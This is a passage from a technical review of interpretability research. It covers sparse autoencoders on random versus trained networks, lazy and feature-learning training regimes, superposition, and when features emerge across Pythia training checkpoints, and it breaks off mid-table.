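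Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders in which either the encoder, which calculates how active each latent is, or the decoder, which holds the latents' directions, started with random values and could change only in limited ways. They tested three versions. In the frozen decoder version, the directions stay fixed. In the soft-frozen decoder version, each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the frozen encoder version, the encoder's weights stay random, and training changes only the thresholds for when each latent is active and the decoder.

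They compared these restricted SAEs with fully trained ones on three kinds of task besides reconstruction:

| Task | What counts as success | Restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A language model predicts from an explanation which passages activate a latent | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing | A few latents are enough to classify a text, for example by language or sentiment | 0.69 | 0.72 |
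| Editing | Swapping latents changes one fact about a subject and leaves others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the editing task, for instance, moving latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there.

These near-ties come mostly from the soft-frozen decoder, which has a lot of room to learn, so they are weak evidence that random directions are almost as good as learned ones. The cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the chance of a random direction reaching that cosine by luck is below 1 in 10¹⁷⁹, by the bound used earlier for random vectors. The encoder is also free to learn throughout training.

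The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and most of their scores are clearly lower. With about 160 latents active, one type of SAE explained 85 percent of the variance in the activations when fully trained and 79 percent when soft-frozen, but only 58 percent with a frozen decoder and 60 percent with a frozen encoder. SAEs with a frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing.

Probing is the exception, because an SAE with a frozen decoder could match the fully trained one's score of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the tens of thousands of latents, some of which will line up with almost any concept by chance. The frozen encoder's latents respond to random directions in a trained network's activation space, yet roughly 30 percent of them scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5. A direction can therefore be explainable even if the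 network has no special use for it.

Small differences on these benchmarks may also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard test suite from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing task. He found that two of its other measures were too unreliable to use and that the rest were noisier than researchers had assumed.

### How many real features an autoencoder recovers

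Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each and configured each with the correct number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and nearly all of those were the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

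The artificial data are very crowded. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical interference with a reading is about 0.45, almost half the strength of a feature. With 160 random directions active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, it would be about 0.26. But crowding alone cannot explain the failures. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK, another type of sparse autoencoder, found only 3 of the 3,200.

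Heap and colleagues compared trained and random models using TopK SAEs, the type that did best here. But even TopK SAEs missed more than half of the features in the more realistic data. So if an SAE finds no latent for a feature, that is weak evidence that the network lacks the feature, whether or not the network has been trained.

The latents also depend on how the SAE itself was initialized. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. The SAEs shared about 30 percent of their latents. At least the other 70 percent therefore cannot be treated as a unique list of the network's features.

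Some latents are much more stable than this. Bricken and colleagues trained two language models from different initializations and found a latent for Arabic script in each. The activity of the two latents correlated at 0.91 across about 41 million tokens. Latents for Hebrew and for DNA sequences matched equally well.

Two SAEs can also describe the same part of the activation space with different latents. One might cover a plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and the other with directions at 30 and 120 degrees. Research in 2026 found that such subspaces can be reproducible even when the individual latents are not. In that case the plane would be a property of the network, while the directions within it would come from the autoencoder.

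## Does gradient descent reuse initial features or build new ones?

A random layer contains many simple features before training, without favoring the ones a task needs. Gradient descent can use these features by adjusting only the weights applied to them, or it can replace them with functions that no unit computed before. Which one it does depends mostly on the size of the initial weights and on how the network scales its output.

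### Training as reweighting

Close to its initial weights, a smooth network is almost a linear function of those weights. If f(w, x) is the output for input x and w₀ is the list of initial weights, then

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + g₁(x)Δ₁ + g₂(x)Δ₂ + …

Here Δᵢ is how far weight i has moved, and gᵢ(x) is the slope of the output with respect to weight i at w₀. The slopes depend on the input, but the random initialization fixes that dependence before training begins. If the approximation stays accurate, training only changes the values of Δᵢ.

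In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training lazy if the network's linear approximation around its initial weights stays good until the end. The approximation is always good for the first few steps. For a two-layer network, it is a random-feature model, so it can efficiently express only what random features can.

Researchers also call the slope functions gᵢ features, and in the lazy regime these do exist before training, almost literally. But they differ from the features a layer carries. For example, the ReLU unit from the beginning, with weights (0.5, −1, 0.2), outputs 0.9 for the input (1, 0, 2). If its output weight is 3, the slope with respect to that weight is the unit's activation, 0.9, while the slopes with respect to its input weights are the inputs multiplied by 3, which gives 3, 0 and 6. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000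 units has about a million of these slope functions but only 1,000 activations. Even in the lazy regime, the network does not use any particular combination of the slope functions until training sets the Δᵢ.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows both kinds of training is y = a·b·x, where b is the input weight, bx is the hidden activation and a is the output weight. Suppose the target is y = 4x, the inputs have an average square of 1, and the loss is half the average squared error. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, the weights change at the rates

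da/dt = b(4 − ab) and db/dt = a(4 − ab)

Multiplying the first rate by a and the second by b gives the same result, so a² and b² always grow equally fast and b² − a² never changes.

If both weights start at 0.01, b² − a² is zero, so they remain equal and both grow to about 2. The hidden activation for x = 1 rises from 0.01 to about 2. If instead b starts at 100 and a at 0, b² − a² is 10,000, and training ends with a at 0.04 and b at about 100.000008. Training has hardly changed the hidden activation and has only fitted the output weight to it.

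The linear approximation is very accurate from the large start. The slope is 100x with respect to a and zero with respect to b, so the approximation correctly predicts that a must rise to 0.04. From the small start, both slopes are 0.01x, so the approximation implies that each weight must grow by about 200, but the real network would then compute roughly 40,000x.

Chizat and colleagues give a general test for laziness, in which they multiply the distance to the target by the curvature of the network's output and divide by the squared size of the slopes. Training is lazy when the result is far below 1. Here the result is |4 − ab|/(a² + b²), which is 0.0004 for the large start and about 20,000 for the small one.

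With only one input, x, the hidden activation is always a multiple of x. Training can change the multiple, but it cannot make the unit respond to anything else.

### When a hidden unit changes direction

A second input removes this limitation. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solve exactly for how the network y = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) trains. Training conserves a similar quantity, the difference between a² and the squared length of the input weights. The table applies their solution to the target 4x₁, with two uncorrelated inputs.

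| Initial a | Initial (w₁, w₂) | Final a | Final (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0, 0.01) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| 100 | (0, 0.01) | 100 | (0.04, 0) |
| 0 | (60, 80) | 0.04 | (100, 0) |

When all weights start small, the unit at first responds only to x₂, and training turns it by 90 degrees so that it ends up responding only to x₁. Reweighting the unit's original activation could not produce x₁, because the hidden layer did not initially carry x₁.

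The unit also turns by 90 degrees when a starts at 100, but the weights move by only about 0.04. The slope functions, dominated by 100x₁ and 100x₂, barely change, so this is lazy training by the formal test, even though the hidden layer has lost one feature and gained another. Small weight changes therefore do not prove that a network has kept its initial features. In ReLU networks, Kunin and colleagues found that large output weights combined with a small initial output could even speed up feature learning. The units quickly changed which inputs activated them, while the weights again moved little.

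With large input weights, training is lazy at first and learns a new feature later. The output weight a first rises to 0.024 in about a ten-thousandth of a unit of time, which gives 1.44x₁ + 1.92x₂, the best fit possible without turning the input weights. The input weights then turn toward x₁, taking about 1,400 units of time to reduce the angle from 53 to 8 degrees.

In a wider layer, training doesn't need to slowly turn a unit's input weights toward x₁. If one unit has input weights (60, 80) and a second has (80, −60), output weights of 0.024 and 0.032 respectively give exactly 4x₁ without either unit changing direction. So whether training builds a new feature depends partly on whether the randomly initialized units already span it.

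### Scale and width as controls

A designer can choose the regime by scaling the output. Chizat and colleagues set up a network so that its output starts at zero, then multiply the output by a constant α. If α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, and the distance the weights move shrinks in proportion to 1/α. Larger initial weights have a similar effect. In a ReLU network with two layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies the output by 100.

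In one experiment, a network with 20 hidden units was trained to imitate a network with three. When the initial weights were small, the 20 units turned toward the directions of the smaller network's three units. When the initial weights were large, the units hardly moved, although the training error still fell almost to zero. In a version with 100 inputs, the error on new examples grew with the size of the initial weights.

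They also tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For the lazy versions, they multiplied the output by ten million. After training, each unit in these versions was still active for the same images as before.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Random features | not given | 84.2% |
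| VGG-11, normal training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, normal training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The lazy networks did not fit their training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned linear problem, so part of the gap reflects slow optimization. They note that another group reached 77.4 percent with a specially designed lazy network. The random features, taken from other work, are a fairer test of fixed features. Their accuracy is within seven points of the best network's, so learned features add only a small part of the accuracy on this task.

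Width affects how much features change, through the same mechanism. Suppose a layer has n units and the network divides the sum of their contributions by √n. To change the output by 1, each unit has to change by only about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. If the network divides by n instead, each unit has to change by about 1, however wide the layer is. As n grows, the change in the features therefore shrinks toward zero under the first scaling but not under the second.

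In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) prove a general version of this for a broad family of rules that set initial weights and learning rates based on width. If training is stable and changes the output at all, then in the limit of infinite width the network either learns features or follows the lazy equations, but not both. The default rules in common software lead to the lazy limit once the learning rate is low enough for stability. These results hold only in the limit, and networks of ordinary width do learn features under the default rules.

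Yang and Hu showed the difference with Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words around it. In the lazy limit, the vectors for American cities and states still looked random after training. In networks that learned features, the vectors for cities separated from those for states, more clearly in wider networks.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the usual conclusion that features stay fixed under lazy scaling. It defines features in a way that lets them evolve even then. It acknowledges, however, that the hidden layer of a network with only one stays random and fixed. The disagreement is therefore partly about which functions to call features.

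### What the data fix and what the initial weights fix

When features do change, the initial weights could still influence what they become. This influence can be calculated exactly in networks without nonlinear functions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, study such networks with a hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. They break the correlations between inputs and targets into modes, each of which links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs with a certain strength.

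For example, suppose one input stands for a canary and another for a robin, and the two targets are 2.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ and 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂. One mode is the sum of the inputs, which captures what the birds share and has strength 4. The other is their difference, which has strength 1. If the initial weights are suitably aligned, each mode follows the equations of the two-weight network, with its strength in place of the target slope. When ab starts at 0.0001 for both modes, the network half learns the sum after about 1.3 units of time and the difference after about 4.6. Rogers's small network likewise distinguished animals from plants before it distinguished one bird from another.

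The correlations in the data determine which two patterns the network learns (the sum and the difference), how strong they are, and the order in which it learns them. The initial weights affect only which hidden directions encode them. For example, the sum and difference might lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one run, and along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) in another.

A random linear layer with as many hidden units as inputs almost always represents both the sum and the difference before training, and training mainly strengthens them and connects them to the outputs rather than creating them. Training can add more to a narrower layer. If a random layer compresses 100 inputs into ten units, a readout can recover on average only a tenth of the variance of any particular input pattern. After training, the layer represents the ten strongest modes exactly.

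The exact solution needs the aligned start, although simulations from small random weights came close to it. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to layers whose initial weights differ in size. It shows that a layer with small initial weights takes on the structure of the task, while one with large initial weights barely reflects it. This can happen even when the slope functions stay fixed, as in the example where *a* started at 100.

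To test whether the learned structure was useful, they trained networks on a hierarchy of living things, then taught each network a new property of one item while holding the rest of the weights fixed. Networks whose input weights had taken on the structure of the hierarchy extended the property to related items, but networks whose input weights had started large and barely changed did not.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) finds a similar separation between content and location in an idealized language model. The analysis starts from a table of which words can follow which contexts. In a small artificial language, the table's strongest mode separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. The analysis predicts that the model learns stronger modes first. The final word and context vectors encode these modes,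 but the data do not determine the vectors' overall rotation.

The analysis assumes that training can set the vector for each context freely, without the network having to compute it from the words. Some of the results also assume at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, but real language models have far fewer dimensions. The results therefore describe the vectors that the prediction objective favors more than those a transformer with limited width will compute.

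### Which regime describes transformers?

The evidence on transformers is mostly indirect. According to *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026), theories of pretraining usually assume either a lazy network, whose features barely change from initialization, or a scaling in which features keep changing, and theories of the second kind now cover some transformers. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) uses the gradients at initialization to derive a rate at which error falls as computation increases, but acknowledges that this rate may not be tight once a transformer learns features.

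Small networks can pass from one regime to the other during training. On tasks such as modular addition, they sometimes memorize the training examples long before they answer new ones correctly, which is called grokking. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) cites Kumar and colleagues, who interpret this delay as a change from lazy training to feature learning. The size of the initial weights, the scale of the readout and the learning rate all affect which regime a network is in. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the same sequence in a two-layer network. At first, the output weights fit the examples using nearly fixed hidden features. Later, the gradient reaching the hidden layer aligns with the task and changes those features.

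The comparisons of trained and untrained language models give more direct evidence of feature learning. If a transformer's activations stayed nearly as they were at initialization, the trained and untrained versions should yield similar latents and respond similarly to disturbances. Instead, only the trained versions had latents for abstract features and the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues measured. This counts against the purely lazy account, but some initial features may still survive training.

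### Which features get a direction

In a layer with too few dimensions for every feature, training also has to settle which features the layer represents. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues show how. The network computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where column i of W is the direction of feature i, Wᵀ reads along the same directions, and b is a list of biases. The loss is the squared error for each feature multiplied by its importance Iᵢ. Without the ReLU and biases, it behaves like

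Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum favors giving each feature a direction of length 1. The second, over pairs of different features, penalizes overlap. In the linear network, the benefit of representing more features than there are dimensions never exceeds the penalty for overlap, so the network represents only as many features as it has dimensions. With a ReLU, two features in opposite directions add no penalty when only one feature is active.

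An example with two features and one dimension shows how sparsity and importance determine whether a network represents both features or drops one. Suppose the features have importances I₁ and I₂, and each is independently present with probability p and a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the network drops feature 2 and always outputs that feature's average, the expected loss is I₂(p/3 − p²/4). If it gives the features opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are present, and the expected loss is (I₁ + I₂)p²/6. With equal importance, sharing the dimension is better when p is below about 57 percent. If feature 2 is only a tenth as important as feature 1, p has to be below 16 percent. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of abrupt switch between dropping and sharing in both their calculations and their trained networks.

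The initial weights influence how the arrangement forms. Suppose the earlier network, with directions starting at 0, 40 and 200 degrees, is trained on one input at a time, at strength 1 and without biases. Two directions less than 90 degrees apart interfere, so gradient descent pushes them away from each other. The directions at 0 and 40 degrees move to about −25 and 65, while the third stays at 200. All three outputs are then correct, so training stops without reaching an even spacing of 120 degrees. A different random start would give different final angles for the same three features.

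In a single dimension, the initial weights can also affect what the network learns to represent. Suppose two features share one unit under the same training conditions. If their weights start with opposite signs, they grow to 1 and −1, and the network reconstructs both features. If they start at 0.02 and 0.01, they grow in proportion and stall at about 0.89 and 0.45. The unit then responds to a mixture of the two features, and no readout can distinguish a strong instance of one from a weak instance of the other. With a second dimension, the features' directions could have turned away from each other.

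Larger toy models also change unevenly during training. Elhage and colleagues report sudden jumps, which they compare to jumps between energy levels in physics.

### Chance overlaps at initialization

Features can share a unit even when there are enough units for each to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity*, trace this to chance. Their network resembles the toy models above but has at least as many hidden units as features. It also has a penalty on the total size of the weights, which favors encoding each feature in a single unit.

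For a given feature, the loss strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them by the same amount. Weights above a threshold therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. If the feature's direction has a squared length of 0.8 and the penalty has a strength of 0.01, the threshold is 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05, so a weight of 0.06 grows and one of 0.04 shrinks. The threshold rises as the direction's length approaches 1, until only one weight remains, usually the one that was largest at the start.

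With m units, two features have a 1 in m chance of having their largest initial weights on the same unit. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and one of them loses the unit. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU suppresses the interference and both features stay. For n features, this predicts about n²/(4m) shared units. With 256 features, that is 64 shared units in a network of 256 units and four in a network of 4,096. Experiments across this range agreed well with the formula.

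In these collisions, the training data determine which features the network encodes, but their location depends on the random initialization. Location can affect behavior because two features with opposite signs on the same unit cancel when they appear together. The training inputs never contained two features at once, so training did not discourage this arrangement. Such sharing would probably be rarer if features appeared together more often.

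### Do networks from different seeds agree?

If initial weights mainly determine where features form, networks that start from different random seeds should learn similar things in different places. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues tested whether such networks learn similar behavior in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021). They trained four small GPT-2 models from different seeds and checked throughout training whether each gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They used 67 kinds of contrast, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell" against "This car had talked to Bell".

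Before training, the models' accuracies across the 67 kinds of contrast were uncorrelated. By 10,000 steps the correlation was high, and it stayed high, so the models tended to do well on the same contrasts and badly on the same ones. Changing the training text made more difference than changing the seed, though that difference shrank as training continued. Models of two sizes also tended to agree on individual sentence pairs, with an agreement score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

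Choshen and colleagues stress that models with similar behavior could have completely different activations. Internal features are harder to compare, because even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can learn mostly different latents. Some features recur across models, such as the latents for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues matched across two language models. That match is good evidence of shared content, but it comes from very small models and from features that stand out in the text.

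Agreement between networks trained from different seeds also cannot show whether training reuses features or builds them. In a very wide lazy network, the random differences between units average out, so the gradients of two networks with different seeds give nearly the same measure of similarity between any two inputs. Such networks would learn similar functions by reweighting features present at initialization. Networks that learn features can agree because the same data push their units toward the same modes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to follow the features of a single network through training.

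## When do features appear during language-model training?

Some developers save copies of a language model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. The Pythia models each have 154 public checkpoints, from step 0, before any training, to step 143,000. Each step processes about 2 million tokens. Researchers can compare checkpoints to study when the network first responds to the same inputs as a feature of the trained model (the feature's content), when it encodes that content along the same direction as the trained model, and when its output starts to depend on that content. At step 0, they have found clear precursors only of a feature's content, mostly for features tied to single tokens.

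### How researchers follow a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) numbers its latents arbitrarily, so latent 5 in an SAE for step 0 has no connection with latent 5 in another SAE for step 1,000. Every method of matching latents across steps can make a feature seem to appear earlier or later than it did.

The simplest method is to train a separate SAE on each checkpoint and match the latents afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, match them by firing pattern. They record how strongly each latent fires at 20,000 positions in a sample of text, correlate these records between neighboring checkpoints, and pair up the latents to maximize the total correlation. They count a pair as one surviving feature if its correlation is at least 0.5, and otherwise as the death of one feature and the birth of another.

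Some of these appearances and disappearances will be artifacts. Paulo and Belrose found that even two SAEs trained on the same activations can share only about 30 percent of their latents, so a feature may seem to vanish because the next SAE happened to miss it. The method can also wrongly link different features. If an early latent responds only to "However", and a later one responds equally strongly to "However" and to other words that are together three times as common, their firing patterns correlate at about 0.5. The method can therefore count a detector for one word as an early form of a much broader feature.

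Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, instead start each SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE and train it briefly on the new activations. In one series, the first SAE took 300 million tokens and the later ones 5 or 15 million. Each latent keeps its number and starts with its predecessor's direction, which favors continuity. But a latent can come to respond to something else, so its number alone does not identify a feature. As a check, Xu and colleagues ran the series backward from the last checkpoint and found the same overall pattern.

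A crosscoder is a single SAE trained on several checkpoints at once. It approximates the activation vector xₜ at each checkpoint t as

xₜ ≈ bₜ + f₁d₁,ₜ + f₂d₂,ₜ + …

All the checkpoints share the strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, but each latent has a separate vector for every checkpoint. The length of that vector measures how strongly the feature is present. If the length is close to 0 at step 512 and 1 at step 10,000, the feature emerged in between. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared two or three checkpoints at a time in three models with about a billion parameters.

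A crosscoder calculates how strongly a latent is active from the activations of all its checkpoints, so the trained model helps determine where the latent is active even at step 0. A latent for plural nouns could therefore have a short but nonzero vector at step 0 just because the random vectors for those nouns don't average exactly to zero. Ge and colleagues checked vector length against probes that used only one checkpoint at a time. The probes tended to detect when a latent was active more accurately at checkpoints where its vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

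Crosscoders can also make new features appear to form during training by splitting one feature into several latents. In Pythia-160M, three latents all responded to repeated passages, but each did so during a different part of training, starting and stopping abruptly. Larger dictionaries produced more of these splits.

### Content at step 0

Most features that Ge and colleagues tracked followed one of two patterns. Initialization features are present at step 0, weaken suddenly around step 128, recover and then slowly fade. Emergent features begin to form around step 1,000. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features were present from the start. Among the features they inspected in a GPT-2 model, the initialization features carried information about individual tokens, and the more complex patterns appeared among the emergent features. Heap and colleagues also found single-token latents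 in random models.

The share of initialization features depends on the choice of checkpoints as well as on the model. Of the 32 checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used, 20 came from the first 10,000 steps, so much of their crosscoders' capacity went to early activations. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted crosscoders to the weights of the output layer, which turns the final activation vector into a score for each token. In Pythia-1B, 24 percent of the features peaked early and then decayed, but only 0.02 percent did when they left out the checkpoints before step 256.

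Xu and colleagues found that at step 0 of Pythia-410M, some latents responded to a single token, such as "century", and others had no recognizable pattern. Features for concepts, which respond to different tokens with related meanings, formed later. For example, both "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()" activate a feature for user authentication.

One study measured how features change during training by taking the 25 examples that most strongly activated each latent at the end of training and running the same texts through earlier checkpoints. The score at each checkpoint is the average cosine between the activation vectors for those examples, minus the average for randomly chosen tokens. Features for single tokens had high scores from the start, because all their examples contain the same token. Features for concepts generally started lower and rose gradually.

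This result does not depend on tracking a latent from one SAE to the next, because the score compares the model's own activations. A low score is weaker evidence that a concept is absent, because the examples might share a component along one direction while differing in most other respects. A probe could then still detect the concept.

Even a single-token feature can change during training. At step 0, one latent responded to "firm" in both "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, the examples that activated it most strongly were all about businesses, such as law firms. The network could detect the word before training, but the feature came to distinguish the word's two senses only during training.

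Stecher and colleagues looked for features that persist during the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They examined four layers of each model at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). They call a feature persistent if they could match it in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 such features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger.

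About a third of these features were already weakly active at step 0, firing at between 0.1 and 1 percent of positions. The share is 31 percent for the larger model. For the smaller one, it is 35 percent in the main text, roughly 40 percent in a caption and 39 percent in an appendix table, where 39 percent corresponds to 20 of 51 features. The table also gives 47 percent of the 43 features that meet a stricter definition and 54 percent of the 37 that meet the strictest, and both of these also correspond to 20 features. However, the text of the same appendix gives 35 percent of the features present by step 1,000, which would be only 13. The smaller model therefore probably had between 13 and 20 weakly active features at step 0, out of 51.

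These precursors may be just token detectors. A latent for one common word, such as "with", would fire about often enough to qualify. Many of the final features are also close to token detectors. In the smaller model, 19 of the 51 respond mainly to things like broken Unicode characters, fragments of Chinese or Japanese characters, and HTML separators. Others are broader, including one for words that open and frame a sentence, such as "Although", "Despite" and "However", but an untrained latent for just one of those words might match it well enough to count as its precursor. Firing patterns at step 0 are therefore good evidence that the network already distinguishes tokens, but not that it groups them by meaning.

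### The first thousand steps

By step 1,000, 37 of the 51 persistent features in the smaller model were present (73 percent), as were 29 of the 49 in the larger (59 percent). The definition of persistence makes early arrival more likely, because a feature that appears in four of the six later checkpoints must have arrived by step 40,000. The strictest definition requires all six, so the 37 features that meet it must have arrived by step 1,000, and the fact that they did adds no evidence. But the four-checkpoint definition does not explain why so many of the 51 arrived by step 1,000 instead of step 10,000 or 40,000.

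Step 1,000 is less than 1 percent of the way through training, but by then the model has processed about 2 billion tokens and its loss has fallen a long way since initialization. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so a model that spreads its guesses evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. The loss of Pythia-160M is somewhat above 5 at step 1,000 and about 2.9 at the end of training.

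The SAEs of Stecher and colleagues had about as many active latents at step 0 as at step 1,000 (3,327 and 3,198 in the four layers of the smaller model), but the latents were organized differently. A broad latent contains a narrower one if the narrower one fires mostly at positions where the broad one also fires. The number of latents that contained at least ten others rose from 190 to 751.

Broad firing at step 1,000 also helps predict which features will persist. A simple classifier ranked a feature that would persist above one that would not about 80 percent of the time. Because persistent features are so rare, only 4 of its 37 highest-ranked candidates were correct, but random guessing would have found fewer than one. The classifier used firing patterns from step 1,000, so its success does not show that anyone could have identified these features at initialization.

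Other measurements show a large change in the same period. He et al. found that the output layers of three Pythia models changed most between steps 512 and 1,600. They also used probes to predict from a token's output weights whether it belonged to a category, such as nouns for animals. Across 35 categories in Pythia-160M, median accuracy rose from 50 percent (chance) at initialization to 87 percent at the end of training. All 35 categories were readable by step 1,000.

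According to Ge and colleagues, before this point the model mostly learns simple statistics about how common each token is and which token tends to follow another. Most emergent features form afterwards. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which detect a repeating sequence and help predict its next token, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When another language model rated 100 features for complexity, the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

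The timing was similar in Pythia-160M models trained from two other seeds and in a GPT-2 model, so it does not depend on one initialization. However, it varies with the model and its training. In OLMo-2-7B, the output layer changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, although this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

### Directions settle later than content

The firing patterns of the persistent features that Stecher and colleagues tracked had nearly settled by step 1,000, but the features' directions at that point were almost unrelated to their final ones. Part of this contrast comes from the method, which links latents only if their firing patterns are similar, regardless of their directions. Crosscoders are stricter, because they give each latent the same underlying firing pattern at every checkpoint and let only its vector differ.

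Xu and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. Each of their SAEs starts from the previous checkpoint's directions, which should make directions look more stable than they are. Most directions still changed a great deal, and many kept moving after their latents' meanings had settled. A direction's similarity to its final version was usually low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and then leveled off.

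Ge and colleagues found that feature directions before step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to those after it, and that the directions rotated more slowly from then on. But they measured this for emergent features, whose vectors are very short before the features emerge. The direction of a vector that short may be mostly noise, and two unrelated directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. They therefore found no sign of the final directions before step 1,000, but their result does not show that existing features moved.

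Stecher and colleagues tested whether directions matter by changing the SAEs of the fully trained models. They removed groups of features from all four layers at once, or reset the persistent features' directions or encoder weights to their values at step 1,000. The table shows how much each change raised the loss. An increase of 0.90 divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.5 on average.

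| Change | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persistent features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Remove similarly broad features that did not persist | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Remove features that contain no narrower ones | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Restore the persistent features' step-1,000 directions | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Restore their step-1,000 encoder weights | 0.58 | 0.44 |

In both models, restoring the old directions was at least as harmful as removing the features, so the final model depends on the features' directions as well as on when they fire. In the smaller model, however, removing the 19 features closest to token detectors (those for broken characters, fragments and separators) raised the loss by 0.91, with a wide margin of error, while removing the other 32 raised it by only 0.001. The experiment is therefore mostly about the directions of token-level features.

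It also does not show that the model was unable to use these features at step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues restored the old directions without restoring the rest of the network. The later weights that read these features may have rotated along with the directions, in which case the old directions no longer match the new weights. Testing whether the features were useful at step 1,000 would require removing them from the model as it was then.

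### When the model begins to use a feature

A layer carries much more information than the model needs for its next prediction. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) broke activations into components at eight checkpoints of seven models, then searched for small sets of components that were enough to rebuild the activations or to preserve the model's predictions. Rebuilding the activations took 73 percent of the available components, while preserving the predictions took only 6.6 percent. Using only the smaller set missed about 96 percent of the variance in the activations but lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The tests used one token position per text, so other positions may have supplied some of the missing information. A feature that is present at a checkpoint may therefore contribute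 little to the model's predictions at that point.

A model can carry a feature before it uses it, and subject-verb agreement is a clear example. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is" because the subject is plural. He et al. trained probes to read the subject's number from the final activation vector of Pythia-6.9B. The probes were almost perfect by step 512, when the model's choice of verb was still at chance. They tested each probe on nouns absent from its training examples, so it could not succeed by memorizing which nouns are plural. Probes given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance.

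The output layer seems to cause part of this delay. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Applying the final checkpoint's output layer to the same activation vector makes "are" more likely. Across similar prompts, this swap raised accuracy from 80 to 92.5 percent. But accuracy fell to 56.6 percent when He and colleagues first rotated the final output layer to match the early one as closely as possible. So the improvement depends on the particular directions that the final output layer uses.

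Bayazit and colleagues followed the effect of individual features on the same kind of task. They estimated how much setting a latent to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb, then compared these effects across checkpoints. If a latent has an effect of 0.2 at one checkpoint and 0.6 at another, the later checkpoint accounts for 75 percent of the total. These shares show when a latent matters most, but not how large its effect is.

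In Pythia-1B, they compared checkpoints after 1 billion tokens (about step 500), 4 billion and 286 billion.

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
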